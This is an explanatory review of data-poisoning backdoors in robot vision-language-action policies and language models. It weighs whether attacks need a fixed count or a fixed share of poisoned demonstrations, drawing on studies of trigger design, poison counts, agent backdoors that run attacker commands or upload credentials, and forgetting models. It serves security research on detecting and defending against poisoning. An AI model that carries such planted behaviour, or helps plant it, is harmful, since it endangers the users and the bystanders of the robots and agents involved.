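# How many poisoned demonstrations it takes to compromise a robot policy trained on large mixtures

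## Robot policies, demonstration data and poisoning

A robot policy is a trained model that turns camera images, readings of the robot's own state and usually a written instruction into motor commands. Many recent general-purpose policies learn by imitation. A person steers a robot through a task while software records the images and movements, and the model learns to reproduce those movements in similar situations. One laboratory can record only a limited amount of data, so developers increasingly pool recordings from many laboratories, many kinds of robot and, lately, volunteers at home. A contributor to such a pool can add recordings that teach the policy a hidden behaviour triggered only by a particular object, word or situation. Security researchers call this data poisoning. Nobody has yet settled how many bad recordings it takes, or whether the number rises as the pool grows.

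### How a policy learns from demonstrations

One recorded run of a task is a demonstration, or episode. It breaks down into a hundred or more timesteps, and each timestep pairs the sensor readings at that moment with the action the operator took. Behavioural cloning, the plainest form of imitation learning, treats every pair as a question with a known answer. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, write the quantity that training minimises as

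L(θ) = −E[ log p_θ(a | I, T, s) ]

where I is the camera image, T the instruction, s the robot's state, a the demonstrated action and θ the policy's adjustable parameters. E stands for the average over all timesteps in the dataset. The loss falls as the policy gives more probability to whatever the demonstrator did. The formula has no term for whether the action was sensible or safe. The demonstrator is right by definition, which is fine as long as the demonstrator is honest.

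Once training ends, the policy runs in a loop. It receives an image and outputs an action, the robot moves, and the next image shows the result, so a small deviation early in a task changes everything the policy receives afterwards. Many policies also predict a short sequence of future actions at once, called an action chunk. *DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses chunks of eight timesteps.

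A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, so it starts with some ability to relate words to pictures. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes three components: a vision encoder, a large language model, and a tokenizer that converts between the model's output and robot motion. For a single arm, the output is typically seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. OpenVLA, an open-source model used in most of the attack studies, sorts actions into 256 bins and predicts the bins much as a language model predicts words. π0, which is also commonly tested, generates continuous motions instead.

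Demonstrations are slow to make because somebody has to perform each one in real time. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) recorded 400 fifteen-second episodes of one arm moving one Lego brick, and the policy they trained placed the brick correctly about half the time. Pooling demonstrations spreads the labour and adds objects, rooms and robots that no single group owns. Open X-Embodiment pooled data from research laboratories on a large scale. For hobbyists, Bühler and Schutera cite a community collection of 481 datasets on LeRobot, an open robotics platform, with 22,900 episodes and 10.6 million frames. They note that these contributions vary widely in quality, recording conditions and contributors' intent, and that nothing guarantees a contributor's good faith. Practitioners call a pooled training set a mixture, and developers usually decide how often training draws on each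 dataset within it.

### Backdoors and what counts as success

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in training that appears only when a trigger is present. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) lists triggers that are words in the instruction, marks in the image, physical objects in the scene, or states of the robot. A poisoned demonstration pairs the trigger with actions the attacker chose, often with the instruction unchanged.

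*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) defines a backdoor by two conditions. The policy's error rate on ordinary inputs must stay below a tolerance σ, and the policy must produce the attacker's behaviour on at least a fraction γ of triggered inputs. Because of the first condition, a policy with a backdoor may pass all of a developer's normal tests, which do not include the trigger.

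An untargeted attack only makes the task fail, while a targeted attack makes the robot do something the attacker chose. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors while a robot is running, shows the difference on a simulated task where the robot should put a can of alphabet soup and some tomato sauce in a basket. Under *BadVLA* (2025), an untargeted attack, the arm wanders off and leaves both items where they were. Under GoBA, the attack of Zhou and colleagues, the arm instead competently picks up a box marked as toxic and carries it away. The attack of Xu and colleagues falls between these, because the attacker chooses an action but not a whole new task. The arm performs its usual task until the trigger makes the gripper open.

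Attack success rates consequently measure different things in different papers. Li and colleagues use three measures in a single benchmark: the share of triggered trials in which the original task fails, the share in which the arm freezes, and the share in which it carries out the attacker's sequence of actions. The failure measure needs particular care because robots often fail without being attacked. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed their trigger object in front of an OpenVLA policy that had no backdoor, and it failed 56% of the time on long tasks. An untargeted success rate of 90% on those tasks is much less impressive than 90% on tasks that a policy with no backdoor nearly always completes. *BadVLA* accounts for this by comparing the attacked policy with an unattacked one, both with and without the trigger.

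Studies also measure the amount of poison in more than one way. The poison count is the number of poisoned demonstrations, M. The poisoning rate is M/(N + M), where N is the number of clean demonstrations. Most robot studies count whole demonstrations, but an attacker may alter only part of each. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the share of altered timesteps was about half the share of altered episodes, so a 1% rate in one paper may not be equivalent to a 1% rate in another.

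### The attacker as a contributor

Pooling demonstrations lets an attacker contribute poisoned data without having any control over training. Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset online and waits for somebody to train on it, without knowing the model's architecture or weights. Guo and colleagues make a similar assumption for fine-tuning, when a developer adapts a pretrained policy with data from the place where the robot will work. Their attacker can prepare the poison with a stand-in model but has no access to the victim's model or training process.

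This attacker is fairly weak. A contributor does not control how long training runs or how often it samples the poisoned dataset, and cannot stop a curator from discarding the data. The trigger also has to occur during deployment, which the contributor cannot arrange through training data. This may be easy if the trigger is an object or a phrase. Guo and colleagues use the arm's starting pose, so they have to assume that a maintenance technician sets it.

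Some published attacks assume an attacker who can do more than poison data. *BadVLA* assumes that the victim has outsourced training to a dishonest provider, who has the model's weights and can change the loss function and optimisation procedure as well as the data. *FlipVLA* (2026) assumes an attacker who flips selected bits in a finished model's parameters without altering any data, so a count of poisoned demonstrations would be meaningless for this kind of attack.

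The success rate of a poisoning attack depends heavily on what the attacker controls. Huang and colleagues compared attacks at a fixed poisoning rate of 1% across four VLAs and four sets of simulated tasks. Their own method tunes the trigger against the model and controls fine-tuning, keeping the updates from clean and poisoned data apart. It made the robot complete the attacker's task in 78.2% of triggered trials, compared with 15.5% for the better of two targeted attacks that rely on poisoned data and ordinary mixed training. Control over training raised the success rate about fivefold at the same poisoning rate, so a claim such as "1% is enough" is hard to interpret without knowing who did the training.

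Contributors can still do harm by supplying poisoned data. *BadVLA* included a data-only attack for comparison, which paired triggered images with random actions. Success on ordinary tasks fell to zero, so no one would have deployed the resulting policy. A few months later, Zhou and colleagues used coherent demonstrations of an alternative task, at a poisoning rate of 10%. Their π0 policies kept their ordinary performance and completed the attacker's task in an average of 97% of triggered trials. The earlier failure seems to have come from the random actions, so it is weak evidence about data poisoning in general.

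### LIBERO and the habit of reporting rates

Most of these experiments take place in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household manipulation tasks. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to study how robots learn tasks one after another without forgetting earlier ones, not to test security. It contains 130 tasks, each with 50 demonstrations that human experts recorded by controlling the simulated arm with a 3D mouse. Attack studies generally use four suites of ten tasks. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but the bowl's location varies. LIBERO-Object varies the object to pick up, and LIBERO-Goal keeps the scene fixed and varies what the robot should do in it. LIBERO-Long, which some papers call LIBERO-10, has tasks that combine several steps.

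A LIBERO suite nominally has 500 demonstrations, but the copies that researchers train on tend to be smaller. Xu and colleagues had 432 demonstrations for LIBERO-Spatial, and *Libra-VLA* (2026), a paper on policy design, reports 1,693 across the four suites, or about 42 per task. A poisoning rate of 1% on one suite therefore means four or five poisoned demonstrations.

LIBERO makes it easy to run many trials. Huang and colleagues ran 500 clean and 500 triggered trials for every combination of model and suite, compared with 80 of each on their physical robot. But a suite is tiny compared with a pooled mixture, and its size barely changes from one paper to the next. Raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 2% on LIBERO-Spatial also raises the number of poisoned demonstrations from about four to about nine, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the rate from the effect of the count.

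Security papers have nonetheless mostly reported the poisoning rate. Li and colleagues test 2%, 4% and 10%. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images and text but do not control robots, also standardises its attacks by rate, describing 1,000 poisoned examples alongside 20,000 clean ones as "approximately 5%". Percentages make it easier to compare datasets of different sizes. They also give a rough gauge of stealth, which is partly why Li and colleagues settled on 4%. On a benchmark of fixed size, reporting the rate loses no information, since readers can convert it back into a count.

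There is a more principled argument for rates as well. If all demonstrations are equally long and training draws on them evenly, the average in the behavioural-cloning loss splits into two parts:

L = (1 − α) L_clean + α L_poison

where α is the poisoning rate. Adding clean data shrinks α, and with it the weight of the poison in the objective that training minimises. Anyone who thinks of poisoning as a tug-of-war between clean and poisoned examples will expect α to decide the outcome.

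### Three candidate answers

On that view, an attacker must supply a fixed fraction of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that research on language models long assumed this, but they found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of very different sizes. Their result suggests that the number of poisoned demonstrations needed to compromise a robot policy might also stay nearly constant, however much clean data is in the mixture. Bühler and Schutera raise this possibility for VLAs but leave it open because their training set had only 320 clean episodes.

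The remaining candidate is the number of poisoned demonstrations for each task or robot that the attacker wants to cover. An experiment by Zhou and colleagues gives this some support. At a poisoning rate of 2%, every task in their dataset could have one poisoned demonstration. At 1%, only half of the tasks had one, and the trigger produced the attacker's behaviour only in those tasks. Apparently, a policy that learned the backdoor with one object did not transfer it to others. Backdoors could also fail to transfer between robots with different arms, cameras or action formats, because the same trigger looks different and the same movement needs different commands.

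Suppose that five poisoned demonstrations in a dataset of 500, a rate of 1%, are just enough to install a backdoor. If the dataset grows to a million demonstrations and the attack depends on the poisoned fraction, the attacker needs 10,000 poisoned demonstrations. That is over two-fifths of the whole LeRobot community collection that Bühler and Schutera describe, and a contribution of that size would be hard to produce and harder to hide. If the attack depends on the count instead, five are still enough, and one volunteer could upload them in an afternoon. Collecting more data from more people is therefore a defence only if the fraction matters; otherwise it just makes the poisoned demonstrations easier to hide.

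If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned demonstrations per task, the total depends on how the dataset grew. Suppose it needs one per task, and the dataset starts with ten tasks of 50 demonstrations each. If the million demonstrations are all recordings of those ten tasks, ten poisoned ones still cover every task, and the total looks constant. If the dataset grew by adding new tasks with 50 demonstrations each, it has 20,000 tasks and needs 20,000 poisoned demonstrations to cover them, twice as many as under the fixed-fraction answer. An attacker targeting a single task would need only one in either case. An experiment can therefore make a per-task count look like a fixed fraction if it adds tasks along with clean data, or like a constant if it adds data but keeps the same tasks.

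## Language-model experiments on a near-constant number of poisoned samples

To separate these answers, an experiment has to vary the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned items the same. Early work on poisoning language models didn't do this, though it showed that an attacker could compromise a model through its fine-tuning data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test attacks on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of mostly public text. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters, and then fine-tuned them into chatbots. Three of their four attacks had a measurable effect on the finished chatbots. The simplest, a denial-of-service attack that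 makes the model write nonsense, still worked at 0.001%.

Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so a given poisoning percentage meant the same amount of poisoned text for every model. Developers normally train larger models on more text. A common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla-optimal training, is 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of that would have to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the next experiment.

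### 72 models and a gibberish backdoor

Souly and colleagues held the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean data. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. This gave eight combinations of model and dataset size, with datasets ranging from 6 to 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they trained separate models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents inserted at random positions, using three random seeds for each count, for a total of 72 models.

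The experiments used the denial-of-service backdoor from Zhang and colleagues. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model with the backdoor writes normally until the trigger phrase appears, then produces gibberish. One advantage of this behaviour is that researchers can measure it during pretraining. To test whether a trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests, they would first have to train the model to refuse them.

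Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. For a text of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) )

where p is the probability that a language model gives to each token x_i after reading the ones before it. If every token were a blind guess among k equally likely options, the perplexity would be k. Souly and colleagues had their models continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. They treated an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was noticeably degraded by then.

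The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, when perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens in the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion for the largest. The attack got no weaker as the poisoned share fell more than twentyfold. In the curves that Anthropic published, the smallest model had the weakest backdoor at 250 documents.

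The same curves may explain why 100 documents failed. In the 7-billion and 13-billion models, the backdoor began to appear after the models had seen about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the full dataset contained 250 or 500 of them. The runs with 100 documents probably ended just before the models would have learned it. The minimum for this backdoor is therefore probably below 250, at least in the larger models.

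The comparison across model sizes increases both the size of the model and the amount of clean data. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could compensate for the extra clean data. The 600-million-parameter model separates the two effects better because Souly and colleagues trained it on three amounts of data, and its backdoor appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents each time. But the largest of those datasets was only four times the smallest. A robotics group that keeps adding demonstrations without enlarging its policy is also holding model size fixed, so the pretraining evidence that applies to it covers a much narrower range of dataset sizes.

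### Language switching in Pythia

For their ablations, experiments that vary one factor at a time, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model, Pythia 6.9B. It suited this work because its developers had published intermediate versions and the training settings. The new backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger, which is a more specific change than producing gibberish but still a simple one.

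Training resumed halfway through the original run and continued for 300 gradient steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of 1,024 examples and updates its parameters once. The poisoning rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%, or roughly 300 to 15,000 poisoned samples over the whole run. Models trained at different poisoning rates had similar attack success rates once they had trained on the same number of poisoned samples, though at lower rates it took more steps and more clean text to reach that number.

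The amount of clean text the model had already seen didn't matter much either. Souly and colleagues took Pythia checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into its original training and trained each on batches of only poisoned samples. With the learning rate held equal, all three had a strong backdoor after four batches.

In one set of runs, poisoned samples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, and a poisoned batch came at every step, every second step or every fifth. Putting more poisoned samples in each batch raised the total number needed, while spacing the batches out had little effect. Souly and colleagues hypothesise that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data. All the samples in a batch contribute to the same update, so a thousand poisoned samples would provide about ten such steps at 10% density but only two at 50%.

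They left this hypothesis for others to test. They expect packing to matter little in realistic attacks on web data, where a few poisoned documents are scattered among millions of batches. Packing may matter more in robot data, since one demonstration supplies hundreds of similar timesteps.

### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

The fine-tuning experiments covered a much wider range of clean data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack success rate still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. Making it switch to German in more than 80% of triggered trials took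 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

In the Llama experiment, the dataset contained one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, for every poisoned example. The additional clean data consisted only of harmless instructions. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated clean data hardly weakens the backdoor, but it didn't test the effect of a large surplus of refusals.

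Souly and colleagues also fitted formulas to the results. For GPT-3.5-turbo the attack success rate was approximately

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. Solving for β at a fixed success rate shows that the number needed grows with log log n, which is extremely slow. For 80% success, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises it by about 17%. The formula for Pythia doesn't contain n at all. Other formulas might fit the same points, as Souly and colleagues acknowledge, so it would be unwise to extrapolate from these to datasets of a very different size.

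The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, mattered more than the hundredfold increase in data. Raising OpenAI's learning-rate setting from 1 to 16 reduced the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. A contributor to someone else's dataset usually won't know this setting.

Most of these runs mixed the poison evenly through the data. When all the poison came at the end, Llama needed more poisoned examples after 10,000 clean ones than after 1,000, so the amount of clean data did matter. Twenty poisoned examples were enough at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this. The "near-constant" result therefore describes poison spread through training, and may not hold for a dataset that a developer adds late.

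### Decay under further training

A learned backdoor can fade with further training on clean data. When Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack's success rate slowly declined. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison, even though the attack had started with nearly perfect success in all the models. In Llama, success dropped almost to zero when the poison came first and about 100,000 clean examples followed.

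Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour weakened the backdoor much faster. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues taught the language-switching models to answer German questions in English. A hundred of these examples brought the attack's success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. A real developer would be less able to target the backdoor this precisely, since the training directly opposed the behaviour that the attacker had planted. Still, a backdoor that has to survive until deployment may need far more poisoned samples than it takes to install one.

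The study didn't test a realistic sequence of post-training stages, models above 13 billion parameters, or behaviours that involve taking actions. Anthropic notes that earlier research had found it harder to plant vulnerable code or bypass safety guardrails than to cause denial of service. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the result makes data-pipeline poisoning more plausible but doesn't establish that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data. That seems right, and it applies equally to a robot that must carry out a sequence of movements.

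### Backdoors in software agents

Two studies from 2026 tested backdoors in agents, language models that act by running commands or calling software tools. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They then trained the models into command-line agents with clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command. They counted a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts, which is a generous measure.

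At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the best attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the largest model, so a backdoor from pretraining can survive realistic post-training. But 0.1% of this corpus was about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried lower rates with a harder trigger, which had succeeded on 20.0% of prompts at 0.1%. With 2,500 poisoned documents, it succeeded on 1.4%. Souly and colleagues needed a tenth as many documents to make models produce gibberish, but their documents were longer, and the total amount of poisoned text was about the same.

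These low-rate results come from a single training run at each rate, and the success rate at 0.01% was even lower, at 0.8%. The corpus stayed at 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned samples and their share of the corpus fell together. The study suggests that an agentic backdoor needs far more poison than a gibberish backdoor, but it does not show whether that larger number would stay constant in a larger corpus. With the same poison and the same amount of text, the best attack's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%.

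*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The backdoor was meant to make the agent add a hidden call that uploads the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. It counted as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. It never installed with 750 or fewer poisoned examples, even when 750 made up 49% of the dataset. With about 1,000 or more, it installed in many runs, with no consistent relationship to the poisoned share.

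This is good evidence against the fixed-fraction answer for backdoors that make an agent take an action, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. The threshold was also not sharp. In one setting, four runs that differed only in random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, with almost identical training losses. Clean data helped keep the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 installed backdoors stayed inactive on nearly all ordinary requests, compared with 31 of 36 in the other cases.

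The required number can be much smaller or much larger than 750. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examined LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train instead of the whole model. As the number of poisoned examples increased from 15 to 24, the backdoor's average success rate rose from 31.1% to more than 90%. Within that range, success depended heavily on which examples were chosen, and some sets of 22 worked while others did not. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested more complicated triggers, which required up to ten phrases to appear together. After 10,000 samples, some models hadn't learned the backdoor with nine phrases, and most hadn't learned it with ten.

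Any near-constant number of poisoned samples is specific to a particular behaviour, trigger and training recipe, so the figure of 250 may not apply to a different attack.

### Cases where clean data changes the outcome

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor, so the number of poisoned samples is not the only factor. In one experiment, they trained a small image classifier on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the wrong label 7, along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When 5, 6, 8 and 9 had the patch, the classifier called them a 7 only 9.8% of the time. After 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch were added to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. Apparently the contrast between pictures with and without the patch led the classifier to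 rely on the patch.

The same pattern appeared in language models. After fine-tuning on 600 archaic bird names, always requested by a user with a particular name, models answered that user's other questions in a 19th-century style in at most 10% of responses. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with modern bird names, raised the rate to 71.9% in one model and 77.3% in another. A minimum number of archaic examples was still necessary. When the second model had only 100 of them in a dataset of the same total size, the rate was 7.7%.

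The effect was strong only when the clean data resembled the poison, and unrelated instructions weakened it. Robot datasets contain plenty of such clean data, since many demonstrations show the same task without the trigger. Diluting a suspicious dataset with more recordings of the same tasks could therefore help the attacker, though Clarke and colleagues didn't test robots.

The effect of an attack on a model's general opinions may depend on the share of poisoned data rather than the number of poisoned samples. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tried to make models favour one company over a competitor, without a special trigger. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, and poisoned 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. At a given rate, the largest model was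 trained on twenty times as much poisoned text as the smallest, but the shift in preference before fine-tuning was roughly the same at every size, particularly at the higher rates.

If the count alone decided the outcome, the larger models should have shifted more, unless the effect had already levelled off. The larger models also saw more repetition but no more variety, because all the poison for a given pair of companies came from the same 40 short texts. Opinions may depend more on the poison's share of the training data than on its count because ordinary text about the same companies counteracts the poison, whereas almost no clean text contains a rare trigger. After clean instruction tuning, the effect shrank more in the larger models, contrary to the trend Hu and colleagues found for agents.

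Graf and colleagues also estimated how much text an attacker would have to post for some of it to reach the training data. They simulated adding comments to web pages and running those pages through a typical filtering process, and about 0.13% of the pages ended up in the dataset with the comment intact. At that rate, an attacker would have to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a corpus. Filtering may remove far fewer of a contributor's poisoned demonstrations from a robot mixture if the developer accepts whole datasets.

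### Models that take images

Most of this evidence concerns text, while a robot policy also relies on cameras. Earlier work on CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions, had already suggested that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their percentage. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) planted three poisoned images in a dataset of 3 million, and the trained model misclassified a chosen picture 40% of the time. They also wrote that a dataset five times larger wasn't much harder to poison.

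The image-poisoning results hardly show that the number of poisoned samples needed stays constant. Attacks with fifteen poisoned images in the larger dataset succeeded only 20% of the time, even though this was the same share as in the smaller dataset and five times the count. With 32 models per setting, that is about 6 successes, against 13 for the smaller dataset, so some of the difference could be chance. The two datasets also differed in content.

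*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) held the poisoning rate constant and enlarged the dataset. Attack success rose quickly until there were enough poisoned samples, then levelled off. If success depended on the poisoned fraction, it should have stayed flat, so the result favours the view that the number of poisoned samples matters. However, it doesn't show whether the number needed rises slowly as clean data accumulates.

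For models that answer questions about images, the success of a poisoning attack depends heavily on the type of trigger. *BackdoorVLM* fine-tuned two such models on about 200 poisoned examples alongside 20,000 clean ones. A text trigger made LLaVA-1.5 refuse to answer in 100% of triggered trials, a pattern blended into the image did so in 97.3%, and a patch on the image had no effect. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) found that three image-trigger attacks on a LLaVA model all failed when 0.1% of the data was poisoned.

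Both studies varied the amount of poison or the trigger but kept the dataset size fixed, so neither tests whether the number of poisoned samples needed stays constant as the dataset grows. They do suggest that this number depends on how easily the model detects the trigger. Many robot backdoors use an object in the scene as the trigger, which the policy can detect only through its cameras, so they may need more poisoned samples than a distinctive phrase does.

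## When the number of poisoned samples matters and when their share does

Clean data can weaken a backdoor in at least two ways. Clean examples that happen to contain the trigger teach the policy to behave normally when it appears, and long stretches of training without the trigger may gradually undo what the policy learned from the poisoned examples. Two small models isolate these effects. They are illustrations based on simple assumptions, not findings, but they help show which theoretical results could apply to robot data.

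### Clean examples that contain the trigger

Suppose that k poisoned examples and c clean examples contain the trigger. All the poisoned ones show the planted action, and all the clean ones show the normal action. A learner that minimises the behavioural-cloning loss will choose the probability p of the planted action that minimises

−k log p − c log(1 − p)

The minimum is at p = k/(k + c). Examples without the trigger don't appear in the formula, because they carry no information about what to do when the trigger is present.

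If the trigger never occurs in clean data, c is zero and p is 1, however large the dataset. The model describes only when clean data interferes with the poisoning, and leaves out how many examples it takes to learn anything at all. It therefore implies that a single poisoned example would be enough, although Souly and colleagues saw 100 poisoned documents fail.

Now suppose the trigger occurs naturally in 0.1% of a million clean demonstrations, so c is 1,000. The attacker needs 1,000 poisoned demonstrations to raise p to 50% and 9,000 to raise it to 90%. With 250, p is 20%. If the clean dataset grows tenfold and the trigger stays equally common, p falls to 2.4% with the same 250. To keep p constant, the attacker has to add poisoned demonstrations in proportion to the clean data, so the attack requires a fixed fraction of the dataset.

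The same p affects different policies differently. A policy that samples its actions from a learned distribution, as π0 does, would produce the planted action in about 20% of draws when p is 20%. Other policies are trained to predict a single action that minimises the absolute error, which is the median of the demonstrated actions. If the clean demonstrations agree with one another, the median stays at the normal action until the poison passes one half, then jumps to the planted one. Such a policy would ignore the trigger with 900 poisoned demonstrations against 1,000 clean ones, and respond to it with 1,100. A policy trained to minimise the squared error would output an average of the two actions, which may match neither. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) similarly distinguish, for classifiers, between estimating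 a label's probability and outputting the label whenever that estimate exceeds one half.

A sampling policy can also go wrong many times in a run, because it draws a new sample for every action chunk. If the planted action has a 2.4% chance of being drawn per chunk, it would appear at least once in about 39% of runs with twenty independent draws. One draw may be enough if the planted action is opening the gripper over a hard floor. A planted task that needs a dozen consistent chunks in a row is much less likely to happen by chance.

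An attacker needs a trigger that is common where the robot works but absent from its training data, and such triggers are hard to find. A coffee mug is often in a kitchen already, but it also appears in clean demonstrations. An odd phrase or a custom-printed object avoids this problem, but then somebody has to say the phrase or place the object. Objects that resemble the trigger matter too. If the policy can't tell a red mug from a red bowl, every clean demonstration with a red bowl adds to c. An object that is missing from one laboratory's recordings may well appear once the mixture includes a few hundred homes.

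Clean demonstrations without the trigger aren't always neutral either, since contrast with similar clean data can strengthen a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model that has one feature for the task and one for the trigger, plus a penalty on large weights. The fraction of the planted trait that the trigger brings out is

L = 1 / (1 + s/k + s/(a + rn))

where k is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The constants s and a reflect how strongly the penalty discourages the learner from relying on the trigger and on the task, and r measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. As matching clean data accumulates, L rises towards 1/(1 + s/k), a ceiling that depends on the poison count alone. With the value of 1,500 that Clarke and colleagues chose for s as an illustration, the ceiling is 0.25 for 500 poisoned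 examples and 0.77 for 5,000.

Their experiments show a minimum count of this kind. They told a model to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael, then trained a fresh copy on those lists mixed with 100,000 ordinary lists for other users. With about 500 or more poisoned lists, the copy began answering Michael in German, though none of the lists contained a German word. But when there were so many clean lists that a training batch held fewer than one poisoned list on average, adding more clean lists made the copy answer him in German less often. The regression model doesn't predict this drop, which may occur because the copy forgets between exposures to poisoned lists.

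### Forgetting between exposures

Suppose that each exposure to a poisoned example strengthens the backdoor by b, and that clean training steps erase it at a rate λ. If k exposures are evenly spaced over N steps, then just after the last one the latest exposure contributes b, the one before it b·e^(−λN/k), and so on. The total is

b(1 − e^(−λN)) / (1 − e^(−λN/k))

The quantity λN measures how much forgetting the whole training run could cause. With b set to 1, the table shows the effect of longer training, first with the same amount of poison and then with twice as much.

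| λN in the original run | 250 exposures | 250 exposures, twice as many steps | 500 exposures, twice as many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 238 | 227 | 453 |
| 10 | 25.5 | 13.0 | 25.5 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

Whether the number of poisoned samples or their share matters depends on how much the policy forgets during training. If it forgets little, the effects of nearly all its exposures to poisoned samples add up, so the number matters and extra clean training hardly weakens the backdoor. If it forgets a lot, only recent exposures still have an effect, and their number depends on the share of samples that are poisoned. Doubling the clean training then weakens the backdoor by almost half, and restoring it requires doubling the number of poisoned samples.

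Language models do learn and forget in roughly this way. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open language model, and inserted passages about invented people and places. In the repeated conditions, each passage appeared ten times, 100 steps apart. The model's log probability for the invented facts jumped after each encounter and then fell back. Chang, Park and colleagues suggest that models learn rare facts poorly because the gain from one encounter fades before the next. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per encounter than the 1-billion-parameter one, and larger batches slowed the forgetting. Gains from verbatim repeats were bigger than gains from paraphrases but faded faster, and the same might be true of near-identical demonstrations from a single contributor.

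However, the forgetting followed a power law rather than the exponential in the formula, so it was fast at first and then very slow. If the fraction of each gain that remains after t steps shrinks as t^(−p), with p between 0 and 1, the total after k exposures spaced evenly over a run of length N is roughly proportional to k/N^p. This lies between the count, k, and the share, k/N. With p = 0.2, a run a hundred times longer would need about 2.5 times as much poison, compared with the same amount if only the count mattered and a hundred times as much if only the share did.

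Neither version of the model explains why twenty poisoned examples worked at the start of Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning but not at the end. If forgetting were the main influence, the late examples should have worked better. They may have failed because the learning rate often falls during training, which would shrink b for late exposures.

For robot data, λ depends on what the clean demonstrations teach. Demonstrations of an unrelated task may barely weaken the backdoor, while those that push the same parameters in the opposite direction could erase it quickly. Fine-tuning on a few hundred clean demonstrations from the robot's new workplace adds more training steps without poisoned samples.

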